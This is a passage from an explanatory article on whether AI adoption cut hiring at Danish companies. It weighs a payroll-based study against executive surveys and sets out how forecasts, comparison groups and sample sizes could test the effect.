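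A fall in hiring concentrated in exposed occupations is what one would expect if AI were replacing work, but Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. A company whose owner wanted to save money, for example, could both buy AI and hire less for that reason.

The method could also produce part of the gap, because it estimates each company's path from only two years, 2021 and 2022, when companies were recovering from the pandemic. A design studio that grew from 20 to 30 people in those years would fall far behind its path if it simply returned to normal growth. If such companies were more likely than others to try AI in 2023, the study would show a shortfall that AI hadn't caused. The economists found that adopters and non-adopters followed their paths almost equally closely before 2023, but they had estimated the paths from those same years, so this is only weak evidence against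 the problem.

The size of the gap is another reason for caution. AI use in 2023 mostly meant early chatbots, and about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. It would be surprising if such tools had removed 15% of the jobs at small companies within three years, when more than 90% of executives in the four-country survey saw no effect. AI probably explains some of the gap in exposed occupations, but the study can't show how much.

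The gap hardly affected the Danish economy as a whole, because small adopters employ too few people. Employment did fall in the industries most exposed to AI, but the economists attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more companies that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

### Small companies in Denmark, large ones in the surveys

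The Danish result seems to contradict the CFO Survey and the S&P Global survey, in which large companies were the ones expecting cuts. In the CFO Survey, they expected to cut about 0.8% of their 2026 headcount.

The studies disagree partly because they use different cutoffs for company size. Many of the Danish companies above 100 full-time staff would count as small in the CFO Survey, where the cutoff is 500. The studies also cover different periods. The Danish figures end in 2025, a year for which American finance chiefs at companies of all sizes reported almost no effect on headcount, and the cuts they expected at large companies were for after that.

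Large Danish companies that adopted AI moved employment from exposed occupations to others, while their total headcount stayed on trend. An executive at such a company could therefore truthfully report reductions in some areas to KPMG and no net effect to a central bank.

Size may also affect what executives notice. The owner of a 20-person company may put two unfilled vacancies down to a quiet year rather than to AI, even though they are 10% of the workforce. A large company is more likely to have a written AI plan that includes a number of jobs to cut. Surveys would then record cuts that large companies have planned but not yet made, and miss reductions in hiring that small companies have already made. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would fail if AI didn't cause the Danish gap.

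### How a proper test would work

Each existing study has only part of what is needed to test executives' forecasts. McKinsey has one-year forecasts and later reports, including some from the same people. The central banks surveyed verified executives and asked about AI's effect separately from total headcount. The Danish economists have payroll records and a comparison group, but no forecasts.

A proper test would start by asking the same companies the same question in every round, with a fixed end date. Executives would estimate their headcount on that date twice, once with their planned use of AI and once without it. The difference would be their forecast of AI's effect, and researchers wouldn't have to guess what "more than 5%" means.

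Surveys should also ask executives for probabilities, because a single answer can look wrong even when the executive judged the odds correctly. Suppose 32 of 100 executives think their company has a 60% chance of cutting headcount, and the other 68 think the chance is 5%. If asked what they expect, 32 will predict a cut. If all 100 are right about the odds, about 23 companies will make one (19 from the first group and three or four from the second). A survey that recorded only "decrease" or "no change" would therefore show an overprediction of 9 points. Some of McKinsey's 18-point gap could have arisen this way.

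The next step is to match the forecasts to payroll records, because company accounts are too coarse. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same companies' annual accounts, the plausible range for the effect ran from about −8% to +5%, which includes both large job losses and large gains.

The researchers then need similar companies that don't adopt AI, or adopt it later, to show what happened to headcount for other reasons. Suppose the two groups turn out like this:

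| | Adopters | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth without AI | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Forecast growth with AI | 1.0% | |
| Actual growth | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The comparison companies grew 0.5 points less than they had expected, so the market was weaker than executives thought. Without AI, the adopters would probably also have missed by 0.5 points and grown by 2.0%. They grew by 1.4%, so the estimated effect of AI was −0.6 points. Their executives had forecast −1.5 points, an error of 0.9 points. Total headcount growth was much closer to the forecast, at 1.4% against 1.0%, because the weaker market offset part of that error. Checking only the total would therefore make the executives' forecasts of AI's effect look more accurate than they were.

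Finding a comparison group for companies that use AI gets harder every year. AI use among the Danish companies surveyed rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues think the companies still without it are no longer a credible comparison. The best solution would be to assign AI at random. A chain with 200 shops could draw lots to decide which 100 get a new AI system first, then compare staffing in the two groups a year later. This would measure the effect at shops but miss any jobs cut at head office.

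The test would also need many companies. If annual headcount growth typically varies by 15 points from one company to another, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of n companies is:

margin of error = 1.96 × 15 × √(2/n)

With 500 companies in each group, about the size of the whole American panel, the margin of error is 1.9 points. The panel's forecast for AI comes to about 0.4 points a year, so one year of its data would not be enough to detect the effect its members predicted. Shrinking the margin to 0.4 points would take about 10,800 companies in each group.

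Because executives have forecast total headcount well, the researchers could compare each company with its own forecast. If that halved the variation, they would need only a quarter as many companies, about 2,700 in each group. Waiting longer would also help, because over three years the expected effect would triple while the random variation would grow more slowly.

Denmark is probably the easiest place to try this, because its official technology survey is already linked to payroll records. Statistics Denmark would only have to add the forecast questions and ask the same companies at the end how they thought AI had affected their headcount. The last question matters because executives' answers about the past are the only outcome data most surveys have. If owners of small companies that adopted AI reported no effect while the payroll comparison showed missing jobs, the 95.7% of American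 answers reporting no change would be much weaker evidence that AI had not affected employment.
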